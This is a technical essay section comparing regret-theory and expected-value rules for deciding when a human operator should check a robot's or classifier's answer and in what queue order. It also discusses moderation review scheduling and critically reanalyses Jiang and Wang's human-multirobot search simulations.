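The squared regret rule reacts more strongly, and its limit falls from 0.80 to 0.68, because the person can now be wrong when the machine would have been right. The allocator then incurs the service cost of 10 and an error loss of 30 that the machine would have avoided. When squared, this difference of 40 counts 16 times as much as a wasted 10, so even a small chance of it matters. Once the person's error rate passes about 12%, the regret rule sends fewer items to the person than expected value does, even though the service cost is only a third of L.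 The halfway result therefore depends on the person being nearly infallible. A higher service cost still lowers the net advantage, provided the person's error rate does not change with it.

The regret limit also depends on whether the person and the machine fail on the same items. Suppose the machine also fails on the 5% of items that the person gets wrong, such as cells in deep shadow. The state with the difference of 40 then never occurs, and the regret limit at x = 10 is 0.75 instead of 0.68. The expected-value limit stays at 0.62 because it depends only on the two error rates.

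People may not respond to such overlaps as regret theory predicts. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025), in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether choices between lotteries depend on which outcomes occur together. Most subjects showed no such sensitivity, and the minority who did pushed the overall result in the opposite direction from regret theory's prediction. An allocator with a regret function would therefore adjust for shared errors in a way that most operators probably would not.

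### Unequal and misjudged error costs

In many searches, a missed object is far worse than a false alarm. The formula can handle this difference if the allocator uses the robot's report, because a wrong report of an empty cell is always a miss and a wrong report of an object is always a false alarm. The allocator then needs only the L for that error and the probability that the report is right.

In the cell with a 0.1 chance of holding an object, a report of "empty" is right about 95% of the time and a report of an object about 21%. If a miss costs 90 and a false alarm 10, expected value justifies a service cost of up to 4.1 for checking a report of "empty" and 7.9 for checking a report of an object. Under the squared regret rule, these limits are 16.1 and 6.6. At a service cost of 7, the expected-value allocator therefore has the person check only the report of an object, while the regret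 allocator has the person check only the report of "empty", which shifts their time towards rare, high-cost mistakes.

An allocator that ignores the report faces both kinds of error at once. The expected-value rule then needs only their average cost, 18 in this example, and justifies a price of up to 5.4. The average is misleading for the regret rule. With a single L of 18, the squared rule justifies a price of up to 7.1, but entering the two errors separately raises that limit to 15.2 because the rare miss dominates the comparison.

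The allocator's value for L may also be wrong. If it uses 20 when an error really costs 30, every price limit is a third too low under both the expected-value rule and the squared regret rule. The effect on the highest p sent to the person depends on the service cost. At a service cost of 12, the mistake lowers the expected-value limit from 0.60 to 0.40 and the regret limit from 0.69 to 0.31. The regret limit falls further because 12 is below half of 30 but above half of 20, so the mistake makes the allocator favour the machine instead of the person. At a service cost of 3, the regret limit falls only from 0.99 to 0.97.

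A high estimate of L can look like regret. Someone who pays up to 7.5 for help at p = 0.9 may be following the expected-value rule and believe that an error costs 75. But if the same person pays no more than 22.5 at p = 0.1, the rule implies an error cost of 25, so a high estimate of L can't explain both limits. Distinguishing a high estimate from regret therefore requires price limits at several values of p.

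### Whether the choices show regret

A more flexible model without any regret does fit all of these limits. Let D(c) measure how bad a cost of c is to the person who bears it, with D(0) = 0 and D(L) = 1. This is a utility function turned upside down. The person should take the item when D(x) is below 1 − w(p). Now set

D(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + q(L − x)).

The condition becomes exactly the regret threshold. D always increases with x, from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = L, so it is a legitimate measure of how bad a cost is. In the squared example, D is 0.2 at a cost of 10, 0.5 at 15 and 0.8 at 20. Someone with these values finds a cost of 10 less than a third as bad as a cost of 30, and a cost of 20 more than two thirds as bad, but feels no regret. At L = 30, that person makes the same yes-or-no choice on every item as someone who follows the regret rule.

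The measurements in Jiang and Wang's 2018 study can't distinguish between the two explanations either. Four of its eight problems set L at 1 (as a fraction of the largest cost) and x at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The answers determine D at those four costs. The other four set L at 0.9 and x between 0.5 and 0.8. Their answers determine D at those costs only as fractions of D(0.9), which no problem measures. For ordinary answers, a single rising D can therefore match all eight points of equal preference, whatever w(p) is.

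Varying the error cost L more widely would help distinguish the utility model from the regret rule, but only if people judge costs by their absolute size. If D(10) is 0.2 and D(20) is 0.8, a cost of 10 is a quarter as bad as a cost of 20. When an error costs 20 and the person costs 10, the utility model sends items to the person up to p = 0.75, while the regret rule stops at 0.50 because the person's cost x is half of L. If people instead judge every cost relative to the largest one in view, a utility function of x/L also gives 0.50, and it reproduces the squared rule at every L.

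Standard prospect theory makes a more definite prediction, because it does not leave the shape of D open. With an exponent of 0.88 and the same Prelec weights, it sets the highest price at about 4.3 for p = 0.9 and 23.1 for p = 0.1. Both lie on the same side of expected value as the regret limits. But the crossing is at a service cost of about 7, roughly a quarter of L. At a service cost of 10, prospect theory therefore sends fewer items to the person than expected value does, while the squared regret rule sends more. Choices in this range could be evidence against one model or the other, though different parameters would move the crossing.

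In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) gave robots a prospect-theory model of their human partners. In user studies, it predicted suboptimal choices better than a model that treats people as rational apart from random noise, and it made collaboration safer and more efficient. These results support modelling people's attitudes to risk, but they don't favour regret theory over other models.

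Theories of regret also make conflicting predictions. Gollier (2016) assumes that people compare what they get with the best alternative they gave up and dislike uncertainty about this comparison. In his model, people who dislike this uncertainty more are more willing to take a risky option over a safe one, especially when the risky payoff is highly skewed. That would favour giving items to the machine even when human help costs little, a case in which Jiang and Wang's model favours the person.

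The most direct test of regret as the cause uses choices that a utility model cannot produce. Baillon and colleagues used each student's own measurements to build 14 sets of three options over which a convex regret function predicts cyclic preferences. On each set, between 6% and 20% of students had cyclic preferences, and the predicted cycle was no more common than its reverse. In simulations of people who followed regret theory but made errors, cycles always appeared in more than 25% of cases, and in about half under realistic assumptions. Among students whose regret functions were clearly curved, those with more convex functions tended to show more of the predicted cycles, but none cycled more than three times. Prospect theory predicted the students' choices better than regret theory did.

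A designer who only needs yes-or-no referrals at a fixed error cost can therefore store D as a curve without choosing a psychological model. The choice matters when items compete for places in the queue, because the allocator then compares the sizes of net advantages as well as their signs. The regret model's net advantage equals the utility model's multiplied by q(x) + q(L − x), a factor that varies with queue position.

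## In what order the person should take the items

In their 2019 paper, Jiang and Wang order the items by net advantage. The allocator can give an item any place n in a line of M places, at a service cost of x_n, or refuse it and keep the machine's answer, so each item has M + 1 options. Items differ only in p.

The allocator scores each item at each place in the order by its net advantage there over the machine's answer, so a refusal scores zero. It then looks for the arrangement with the highest total score, with at most one item in each place.

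As an example (not Jiang and Wang's), suppose that the first three places cost 3, 6 and 9, that an error costs 30, and that three items have p = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. With the squared regret function q(d) = (d/30)² and w(p) = p, the net advantages are:

| Item | First place (cost 3) | Second place (cost 6) | Third place (cost 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| p = 0.7 | 0.236 | 0.164 | 0.084 |
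| p = 0.8 | 0.154 | 0.096 | 0.026 |

Serving the least reliable answer first and the most reliable last gives 0.400 + 0.164 + 0.026 = 0.590. The reverse order gives 0.154 + 0.164 + 0.200 = 0.518. The other four orders fall in between.

### The 2019 algorithm

Three items have only six full orders, but ten have almost 10 million arrangements if the allocator may refuse some. Jiang and Wang assumed that an exact solution required checking all of them, roughly N! for N items. That would take too long while robots wait, so they wrote a faster approximate method with three steps:

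1. **Set the length.** The allocator starts with one place and adds more, one at a time. After each addition, it counts the items that would have a positive net advantage in the last place. It stops when there are at least as many places as such items.
2. **Reject items.** It refuses every item whose net advantage in the last place is zero or negative.
3. **Fill the line from the back.** For each place, it picks the item that would lose the least net advantage by moving one place further back. For the last place, moving back means being refused.

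In the three-item example, every item has a positive net advantage even in third place, so the line has three places and the allocator refuses nothing. An item in third place would lose its whole score if refused, which is 0.200, 0.084 or 0.026. The item with p = 0.8 would lose the least, so it goes last. The item with p = 0.5 would lose 0.100 by moving from second place to third, and the item with p = 0.7 would lose 0.080, so the item with p = 0.7 goes second. The item with p = 0.5 goes first, and this order is the best one.

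The published steps can go wrong when many items are alike. Suppose ten robots each have p = 0.7, the service cost rises by 1.5 with each place, and the allocator uses expected value. All ten robots have a positive net advantage at the fifth place, so the allocator adds a sixth. There the service cost is 9 and the net advantage is zero, so no robot is suitable. The allocator stops at six places and refuses all ten, although serving five would gain 22.5. The remedy is to use the longest line whose last place gives a positive net advantage to at least as many items as the line has places.

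### Why the problem reduces to sorting

Finding the best order does not require checking every order. An item's score depends on its own place and not on which items hold the other places, so this is an assignment problem, which standard methods solve in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of N. In 2022, *Risk-aware Decision-making in Human-multi-robot Collaborative Search* proved that the problem reduces to sorting, which is easier still.

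The formula for net advantage shows why sorting is enough. Write S(x) for q(x) + q(L − x), the factor that separates the regret model from the utility model. Collecting the terms that contain w(p) turns the net advantage into

q(L − x) − w(p) × S(x).

The first term depends only on the place, so for a line of fixed length, its sum is the same in every order. In the example, the sum is 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.94. The allocator therefore only has to minimize the sum of the products w(p) × S(x). It does this by pairing the largest w(p) with the smallest S(x), the next largest with the next smallest, and so on. If any two items break this pattern, swapping them lowers the sum.

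In the example, S is 0.82 at a cost of 3, 0.68 at 6 and 0.58 at 9. The most reliable answer belongs in third place because S is lowest there.

For any Q that is convex from zero upwards, S falls until the service cost reaches half of L and then rises again. As long as all the costs are below half of L, the person should take the items with the least reliable answers first. Moving an item later, from a cost of 3 to a cost of 9, cuts what the person saves if the machine is wrong from 27 to 21 and raises what the person wastes if the machine is right from 3 to 9. Both amounts change by 6, but after squaring, the drop in savings is four times the rise in waste. Delay therefore does more harm when the machine's answer is more likely to be wrong.

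When all the costs are above half of L, the pairing reverses. If two places cost 18 and 21 and two items have p = 0.05 and 0.15, putting the more reliable answer first gives 0.143, compared with 0.137 for the opposite order. The 2019 algorithm picks the worse order here because it always puts the most reliable answer last. If some costs are below half of L and others above, the most reliable answers should go in the places with costs closest to half of L.

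This reversal should be rare in a search for objects. When the service cost exceeds half of L, an item goes to the person only if w(p) is below 0.5. But if the question is whether a cell holds an object and both mistakes are equally bad, a machine that is probably wrong can give the opposite answer, so its p never falls below 0.5. The reversal can still matter for someone who underweights a probability of 0.5, or for a question with more than two possible answers.

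The reversal also can't occur under either of Jiang and Wang's cost schedules. In the lower one, none of the ten places costs more than half of L. In the higher one, only the first two places, at 10 and 20, cost less than an error. S is q(10) + q(20) at both, so the order of two items makes no difference.

Sorting also determines which items the person should take. Each item's score falls as w(p) rises, so a line with M places should always contain the M least reliable answers. If costs stay below half of L, the allocator can go down the list from the least reliable answer and stop at the first item that would not gain from the next place. Above half of L, this test can fail because adding a place may change the order of the items ahead of it. The allocator can instead calculate the best total for each possible line length. For ten requests, it then compares 11 totals, including zero for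 an empty line, instead of almost 10 million.

### Why expected value is indifferent to order

If Q is a straight line, S(x) = x + (L − x) = L at every place, so no place is better suited to one item than to another. The total gain is the sum of what the person's help is worth on each item, minus the sum of the costs of the places used, and reordering the items changes neither sum.

In the three-item example, help is worth 15 on the item with p = 0.5, 9 on the item with p = 0.7, and 6 on the item with p = 0.8. The expected-value allocator serves only the first two. Help on those two is worth 24 in total and their places cost 9, so the gain is 15 in either order.

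Serving the item with p = 0.8 as well would add 9 to the total over all items, whatever its place in the order. In third place, the item itself would account for all 9. In first place, it would account for only 3, but it would push the other two items back one place each, adding 3 for each of them.

Probability weighting alone doesn't create a preferred order either, because S contains no probabilities. The regret order comes entirely from the curvature of Q. For someone with a concave Q, S is highest in the middle, and the most reliable answers should go first while costs are below half of L.

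### What the regret order assumes

Yes-or-no choices at one error cost can't establish this order, because they show only the signs of the net advantages. Multiplying every net advantage at a given service cost by a positive number leaves each separate choice between machine and person unchanged, but it also multiplies S by that number, so it can change the best order.

Dividing by S gives the utility model, in which the three-item example totals about 0.774 in all six orders. Dividing by S twice reverses the order and puts the most reliable answer first. Jiang and Wang's measurements can't distinguish between these models, because they locate only the points where the net advantage is zero.

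The result also depends on comparing every place in line with the machine's answer. Jiang and Wang chose this common reference because an item should go to the person only if a place is at least as good as keeping the machine's answer. That comparison is sensible for deciding whether to refuse an item, but an allocator that has already decided to serve two items could compare their places directly. Moving an item from a cost of 3 to a cost of 9 adds 6 whether the machine was right or wrong, so the disadvantage is Q(6) for every item. If two items swap these places, one loses Q(6) and the other gains Q(6), whatever their values of p.

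Adding the scores across items is a further assumption. Someone responsible for the whole line incurs a total of 3 + 6 + 9 = 18 in any order, and the person answers all three items correctly. Because the totals are equal, regret theory gives a difference of Q(0), which is zero, so there is no regret about the order.

The least-reliable-first order follows from scoring each item separately against the machine and adding the scores. Operators might evaluate an order this way, but their choices about single items can't show that they do. A better test would be to ask them to choose between two orders of the same items, or to say how much they would pay to move an item forward.

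### Items that differ in waiting cost and service time

Some orders have a higher expected value than others when items differ in how much harm a delay does or how long they take to handle. A robot that blocks a corridor may do more harm per minute than one stopped in an empty room, and a clear photograph takes less time to judge than a long video. Position costs such as 1.5n leave out these differences, because they treat every item ahead in line as adding the same delay and that delay as equally harmful for every item.

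Suppose item A takes the person 2 minutes and loses 4 units of value for each minute until it is finished, while item B takes 1 minute and loses 3 units per minute. If the person takes B first, B is finished after 1 minute and loses 3 units, and A is finished after 3 minutes and loses 12, for a total of 15. If the person takes A first, A loses 8 units and B loses 9, for a total of 17. The person should take B first even though A loses value faster, because delaying A by 1 minute loses 4 units, while delaying B by 2 minutes loses 6.

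The same comparison works for any two neighbours in line. Let c be an item's waiting cost per minute and t its service time. Putting A first adds c_B × t_A to the cost of B, and putting B first adds c_A × t_B to the cost of A. A should therefore go first when

c_A / t_A > c_B / t_B.

Swapping two neighbours doesn't affect any other item, because the pair takes the same total time in either order. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order lowers the total cost, so the best line runs from the highest c/t to the lowest. In the example, c/t is 2 for A and 3 for B, so B goes first.

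Queueing theorists call this the cµ rule, where µ is the service rate, or 1/t. It means serving the shortest item first if waiting costs are equal, and the item with the highest waiting cost first if service times are equal. If both are equal, which is the case that position costs describe, every order has the same total waiting cost.

The example also shows how to include an item's effect on the rest of the line in its service cost. If the person is already going to serve A, putting B in front adds a waiting cost of 3 for B's own minute and 4 for A's extra minute. B's service cost is therefore 7, and the expected-value rule should send B to the person only if (1 − p)L is more than 7. An allocator that counts only B's own waiting cost would send B to the person whenever (1 − p)L is more than 3.

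The machine's reliability can also affect the order under expected value, if delay does more harm when the machine is wrong. Suppose a post that the machine has judged acceptable stays online while it waits for review, and causes harm h per minute if it breaks the rules. If the machine is right with probability p, the expected waiting cost is (1 − p)h per minute. For posts with equal h and equal review times, the cµ rule therefore puts the machine's least reliable answers first. A convex Q gives the same order at low service costs, but here the order doesn't depend on regret. In the robot search, x_n is the same whether the robot's detection was right or wrong, so this reason doesn't apply.

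### Ordering reviews of online posts

The order of Facebook's queues for human review resembles the cµ rule, but the rule's assumptions often fail there. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to plan these reviews. The paper defines the value of a review as the rate of bad experiences it prevents relative to its cost and effort. A simple version uses the predicted number of views, the severity of the suspected violation, and the review time, which ranges from a few seconds to many minutes. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes another measure, which multiplies severity by predicted future views plus a constant. This measure leaves out review time, so used alone it would rank a short review no higher than a long one that prevents the same harm.

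Makhijani and colleagues give several reasons why results about the cµ rule don't apply directly to reviewing posts. The numbers of posts and reviewers change over time, and there may not be enough reviewers for the work. The severity of a post is unknown until someone reviews it. The cost of delay depends on views, which can surge and then stop, whereas the theory typically assumes a known cost that rises at a steady or increasing rate.

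A generalised cµ rule covers costs that rise at an increasing rate. It replaces c with the rate at which an item's cost is currently rising, so an item can move up the line as it waits. Jan Van Mieghem argued in 1995 that this rule is close to optimal when the person is busy almost all the time. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, found that his argument stated a key step without proof and used each item's total time in the system, which is unknown until the item has been served. They proved the result for the version that uses how long each item has already waited, under a somewhat stronger assumption about how costs rise.

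They also studied what happens when a program guesses each item's class, such as ordinary abuse or hate speech against a protected group. An item's waiting cost depends on its true class, but the obvious method uses the waiting cost of its predicted class. If the program makes mistakes, each predicted class contains a mixture of true classes.

For example, suppose each minute of waiting causes 10 units of harm for an urgent item and 2 for a routine one, and only 30% of the items that the program labels urgent really are. Delaying an item with this label then causes an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 units of harm per minute. If all reviews take equally long, the person should review it after an item known to cause 5 units per minute, although trusting the label would put it first. Lee and colleagues make a similar correction using the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often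 items of each true class receive each predicted class. In a simulated queue of real online comments with ten classes, their rule led to less harm from waiting than the best of 672 configurations of a deep reinforcement learning method.

### When it pays to wait for information

Averaging over an item's possible costs is not always enough, because waiting can reveal which of them is the actual one. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one text post and one video arrive in each period, and a reviewer can handle only one post per period. An unreviewed text post costs 2 in each of five periods, or 10 in total. Every unreviewed video costs 3 in its first period. After that, half of the videos cost nothing, and the other half go viral and cost 6 in each of the next four periods.

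A new video causes a larger loss than a new text post in the current period (3 against 2) and a larger expected total loss (15 against 10). An allocator that ranks posts by either figure therefore always reviews the new video, and half of those reviews prevent a loss of only 3. It would do better to let each video wait one period, review it if it goes viral, and otherwise review the new text post.

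Reviewing every new video leaves all the text posts unreviewed, at an average cost of 10 per period. Waiting costs 3 per period for the new video and leaves half of the text posts unreviewed, which adds 5 on average. Waiting therefore reduces the total from 10 to 8, though the paper does not state these totals.

Gocmen and colleagues find such orders in general by assigning each review a value that reflects how scarce reviewers are. An item's rank is its loss in the current period plus its expected future loss. The future loss can't exceed the value of a review, since the allocator could always use one later. In the example, one more review would prevent a loss of 10, so a review's value is 10. A video that has gone viral ranks at 16, a new text post at 10 and a new video at 8. The new video's rank is its current loss of 3 plus 5 for the even chance that it will need a review valued at 10.

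This price plays a similar role to x in the expected-value rule, but it comes from competition for the reviewer's time rather than from wages or a fixed schedule. The method is close to optimal in large systems with more work than reviewers can do. It assumes that the allocator knows the probability of each change in cost and that a review ends the cost.

Gocmen and colleagues compared a simplified version of the new method with three rules that platforms use. One ranks posts by their probability of breaking the rules, another multiplies that probability by recent views, and the third multiplies it by predicted future views. The simulations used real view histories from YouTube videos but invented probabilities of a violation. Over a wide range of reviewer numbers, the new method reduced views of violating posts by at least 3.6% compared with existing practice. It needed 11% to 20% fewer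 reviewer hours to achieve the same result as existing practice. The improvement comes from better timing, since the reviewers and the machine's estimates were the same under every rule.

### When a person has to follow the order

All these calculations assume that the person works equally well in any order. *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* (2006) reports simulations of robot supervision in which a version of the shortest-item-first rule reduced robots' idle time and let one operator manage more robots. Experiments with real operators gave less encouraging results.

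In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues had people use a team of robots that sometimes broke down to search a simulated building for victims. In one condition, operators saw an alarm for every failed robot and chose which to help. In another, they saw one alarm at a time, in order of arrival, and had to deal with it or give up on the robot before they could see the next.

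In the first experiment, 30 people each controlled six robots, and all the failures were equally hard to repair, so their order should have made no difference. But when the system imposed the order, operators were slower to select a robot after a victim appeared on its camera. These delays came to 1,548 seconds on average, against 1,303 when operators chose freely. The number of victims found did not differ significantly.

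The second experiment used eight robots and failures with different repair times, and added a condition that showed the quickest repair first. Another 30 people took part.

| Average per session | Free choice | Quickest repair first | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims seen on camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Wrongly marked victims | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 |

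Showing the quickest repair first led to about 8% more repairs than order of arrival, a difference just short of the usual 5% significance level, but it did not lead to more repairs than free choice. Operators with free choice overlooked more victims and reported more frustration, so they may have repaired more robots by paying less attention to the search, which was their main task. We can't tell from these results which condition was best overall without deciding how much each missed victim and each idle robot matters.

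The rule may also have optimized for the wrong objective. Quickest repair first matches the cµ rule only if a minute of idle time matters equally for every robot. An operator who could see the map and the camera images might have had good reason to help a robot in a promising area before one that was quicker to repair.

Lewis and colleagues suggested that the results may have been disappointing because operators find it harder to switch tasks when they don't choose the switch, or because the imposed order conflicted with what they intended to do. They also suspected that the system sent people to distant robots, where they had to work out their surroundings again. *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, a later analysis of the same data by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, reports the distance between each robot an operator selected and the previous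 one. In the first experiment, the average was 23.1 with free choice and 22.7 with the imposed order, and in the second the three conditions did not differ significantly. So operators who chose for themselves were not doing better by staying with nearby robots.

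## What the search simulations found

Jiang and Wang tested the referral rule and the queue order together in their 2019 search simulation. They compared a team whose decisions all followed regret theory with one whose decisions all followed expected value.

The ten robots search 1,000 cells for 100 objects, with L = 30 and up to three services per time step. In the milder condition, the robots' sensors are right 70% of the time and service at place n costs 1.5n. In the severe condition, the sensors are right 50% of the time and the service cost rises to 10n to represent a very tired operator. For the regret team, Jiang and Wang used the parameters of subject 12, one of the 12 engineering students in their 2018 study. They generated the robots' observations once and saved them so that both teams searched in the same environment.

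| Result | Milder, regret | Milder, expected value | Severe, regret | Severe, expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items the operator handled | 970 | 349 | 44 | 134 |
| Objects found | 100% | 66% | 15% | 19% |
| Duration in steps | 385 | 168 | 58 | 72 |
| Average queue length | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.84 |

In the milder condition, the regret team used the operator almost three times as often as the expected-value team and found every object, but took more than twice as long. In the severe condition, the regret team used the operator a third as often as the expected-value team and found slightly fewer objects. These differences in operator use match the rule that a convex Q favours the person when the service cost is less than half of L and the machine when it is more.

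### Why the expected-value team missed a third of the objects

Jiang and Wang do not explain the 66%, but Bayes' rule comes close to reproducing it. The calculation below is not theirs.

At the average prior probability of 0.1, a robot with a 70% accurate sensor reports an object in 34% of cells, correctly in 7% and wrongly in 27%. As in the earlier example, only 21% of these reports are right, compared with 95% of reports of an empty cell.

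When help is valued by expected value, the operator's help with a report of an object is worth about 23.8 on average. Even in a cell with the highest prior, 0.2, that help is worth 18.9, while the penalty for tenth place in the queue is only 15. The expected-value team therefore sends every such report to the operator, however long the queue is.

Help with a report of an empty cell is worth about 1.4 at the average prior, just under the 1.5 penalty for taking the first place in the queue. In cells with a prior above about 0.11, help is worth more than 1.5 but never more than 2.9, and the penalty for the second place is 3. The operator therefore checks a report of an empty cell only when the prior is above about 0.11 and no other robot is waiting. The queue should rarely be empty, since ten robots are searching and each reports an object in about a third of the cells it visits.

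On this reconstruction, the operator should handle about 340 items and the team should find about 70 objects. In the simulation, the operator handled 349 items and the team found 66 objects. These figures would typically vary by chance by about 15 and 5 between random maps, so the reconstruction fits the results well. The 34 missed objects were probably in cells that a robot had reported as empty and the operator never saw.

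The regret team also sent most reports of empty cells to the operator. Jiang and Wang do not list subject 12's parameters, but this can happen with the squared Q and the Prelec weights used earlier. With those functions, sending a report of an empty cell at the average prior is worthwhile up to a service cost of 8.3, which is enough for the fifth place.

As a result, the operator looked at 970 of the 1,000 cells, and the robots served mainly as moving cameras. On average, half the robots were waiting in the queue. An allocator with no model of choice would also find all 100 objects if it sent every cell to the operator, who would need at least 334 steps at three services per step. Finding all 100 objects therefore reflects how much the operator looked at, and is not evidence that regret theory picks the right cells.

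### What happened in the severe condition

A sensor that is right half the time gives no information. The robots report an object in half of all cells, and at the average prior 90% of those reports are wrong. Help with a report of an object is worth 27, which is enough for the first place (10) and the second (20) but not the third (30). Help with a report of an empty cell is worth 3, which is not enough for any place. The expected-value team should therefore accept two requests per step. It averaged 1.86, or 134 services over 72 steps.

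The regret team averaged 0.76 services per step, which suggests that it usually accepted the first place and refused the second.

These rates also imply that the robots used their actual reports. Jiang and Wang define p as the robot's chance of being right before it looks at the cell, which would be 0.5 everywhere in the severe condition. At that value, help would be worth 15, enough for the first place only, and the expected-value team could not have fitted 134 services into 72 steps.

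The simulated program also seems to have set the length of the line differently from the published algorithm. When three or more reports of an object are waiting, the published steps would refuse them all, because the third place carries a penalty of 30 and no report is worth that much. Robots reported objects in half of their cells, so this would have happened often, and the average could hardly have come so close to two.

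Subject 12 may be unusual. If the subject takes probabilities at face value, refusing the second place at p = 0.1 means that wasting 20 counts more than nine times as much as saving 10. A power function would need an exponent of about 3.2 to produce this, or about 2.2 with the Prelec weights. The Rotterdam students whose regret functions Baillon and colleagues measured had an average exponent of 1.37. With that exponent and the same weights, the regret team would have accepted the second place and behaved almost exactly like the expected-value team. The apparent taste for risk in the severe condition may therefore reflect subject 12 more than people in general.

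### Why the severe search may have ended early

Both teams found surprisingly few objects in the severe condition, and Jiang and Wang do not explain why. A robot with a 50% sensor reports an object in half of the cells that hold one, so a search of the whole map should find about 50 of the 100 objects. The teams found 15 and 19 and stopped after 58 and 72 steps, although the expected-value team had searched for 168 steps in the milder condition.

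The stopping rule is a possible explanation. The team knows how many objects there are and stops searching once it has found them all. If the program counted every accepted report of an object as a find, including false alarms, the search would end after 100 accepted reports.

The results are consistent with this. The operator handled 134 reports for the expected-value team and would have confirmed about 13 of them. The other 87 finds would be unchecked reports. That makes 221 reports of an object, and at a prior of 0.1 about 22 of them would be real. For the regret team, the same calculation gives about 4 confirmed reports, 96 unchecked ones, and 14 real objects. The reported numbers of real objects were 19 and 15, well within the range of chance.

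If the program worked this way, that would explain both the short searches and the low percentages, though it doesn't prove that the program did. It would also mean that more than 80 of the 100 "objects" each team found were false alarms. The regret team would have reached 100 and stopped sooner because it checked fewer reports. In the milder condition, the expected-value team would have avoided this problem because the operator checked every report of an object and rejected the false ones.

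### Whether the regret team did better

Jiang and Wang call the regret team's behaviour appealing because the team puts in extra effort when the operator is fresh and saves effort when the operator is tired. They report objects found, services and steps, but not the total cost, which the expected-value rule is designed to minimise.

In the milder condition, the regret team used 621 more services than the expected-value team and avoided 34 misses. At L = 30, those misses would have cost 1,020, or about 1.64 per extra service. Only the first place in line costs less, at 1.5. If the reconstruction is right and the expected-value team had no false alarms, extra services costing more than 1.64 on average would have raised the total cost.

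They almost certainly did. Suppose that each robot's service cost depends on the place it holds when the operator serves it. The operator can perform up to three services per step, so that place is always one of the first three. The regret team needed 970 services in 385 steps, so it must often have used the second and third places. The total service cost is lowest if the services are spread evenly over the steps and highest if as many steps as possible have three services. The following ranges come from this calculation, not from Jiang and Wang.

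| Strategy in the milder condition | Cost of misses | Service cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0 | 2,633 to 2,909 | 2,633 to 2,909 |
| Expected value | 1,020 | 815 to 1,046 | 1,835 to 2,066 |
| Call every cell empty without searching | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

The regret team therefore cost at least 560 more than the expected-value team. Under Jiang and Wang's costs, it was only slightly better than not searching at all. If the cost were instead based on each robot's place in line when it joined, the gap would probably be wider, because the regret team's line was about twice as long.

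The simulation can't show that a designer needs regret theory to get a more thorough search, because it compares regret theory with an expected-value rule that uses an error cost of L = 30. That figure is arguably too low for a missed object. In a search for survivors, finding all 100 could easily be worth an extra 621 looks through a camera. For the regret team to do better overall, the error cost of a miss would have to be at least 47 to 62, depending on the true service costs. But if the error cost is that high, the designer can enter it into the expected-value rule, which would then also check more reports of empty cells.

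The regret team found 34 more objects but also took 217 more steps. When delay is dangerous, as it is for injured people, whether the extra objects justify the extra time depends on when each object was found, and the results include only the total duration.

In the severe condition, the stated costs also give little reason to save the operator's effort. Jiang and Wang argue that a tired operator's help would improve the outcome only marginally, but checking a report of an object at the second place costs 20 and avoids an average loss of 27, so the regret team loses 7 on average each time it refuses one.

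Both teams have a more basic problem: when the operator does not take an item, the robot accepts its own detection, even when the available evidence strongly suggests that the detection is wrong. In the severe condition, it accepts reports of an object that are wrong 90% of the time. Calling the cell empty instead would be wrong only 10% of the time, for an average loss of 3. Since using the operator adds a loss of at least 10, the policy with the lowest average loss would be to call every cell empty and never ask for help.

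That policy would find no objects, which no one would accept in a real search. It scores best because objects are rare and Jiang and Wang penalize a miss and a false alarm equally. In the milder condition, declaring the cell empty after a report of an object would lower the average value of help from 23.8 to 6.2, and the operator would then be worth calling only up to the fourth place. An expected-value designer could therefore build a better team than the one in the simulation, so comparisons with that team are weaker evidence about regret theory than they seem.

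### What else limits the comparison

Jiang and Wang changed the sensors and the service cost together, so the results can't show how much either one mattered. The reconstruction suggests that, for the expected-value team, worse sensors increase the demand for the operator and a higher service cost reduces the operator's use. With 50% sensors and the lower service cost, the robots would report objects in about 500 cells and the operator would check all of them, up from 340 with 70% sensors. With 70% sensors and the higher service cost, the team would accept only about two requests per step at the average prior. Two further runs, one for each missing combination, would separate these effects.

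The missing count of false alarms matters most in the severe condition, where most reports of an object are wrong and the operator checks few of them. A team can raise its percentage of objects found just by reporting more objects. Without a count of false alarms, the 15% and 19% are weak evidence of which team searched better. The difference of four objects on one random map could also easily be chance, unlike the much larger differences in the milder condition.

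The robots also plan their routes without considering the operator. Each robot weighs the expected cost of an error in a cell against the cost of travelling there. Jiang and Wang designed the path planning separately from the referral decisions, and acknowledge that this ignores how the two affect each other. In the main simulation, the routes could not reflect where objects were likely to be. The sensor was right 70% of the time whether or not a cell held an object, which made the expected error cost 9 everywhere, so cells differed only in distance. To illustrate the planner, Jiang and Wang used a sensor that was right 90% of the time when an object was present and 70% when there was none. With that sensor, cells that are more likely to hold an object have a lower expected error cost, which draws the robot towards them.

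No person took part in the search. Jiang and Wang write that the regret model's decisions are "more acceptable" to the operator, but they did not ask one, and subject 12 had only answered questions about a warehouse. The simulated operator never makes a mistake, whether fresh or very tired. In the milder condition, it answers 970 requests in a row correctly, even though at least 870 of them concern empty cells.

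### The 2022 simulations

*Risk-aware Decision-making in Human-multi-robot Collaborative Search* tested the regret model again, replacing the approximate ordering method of 2019 with exact sorting. According to its abstract, the regret-based decisions were "more advantageous" in simulation than those based on expected value, but the abstract gives no figures and does not define the advantage. If the measure was again the share of objects found, the objection to the 100% result in the milder condition would apply here too.

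The paper uses data from three participants in an earlier study by Jiang and Wang, so it is not a trial of operators working with a search team. Using three people rather than one helps show how much the results depend on whose choices the allocator copies, but three are too few to represent operators in general.

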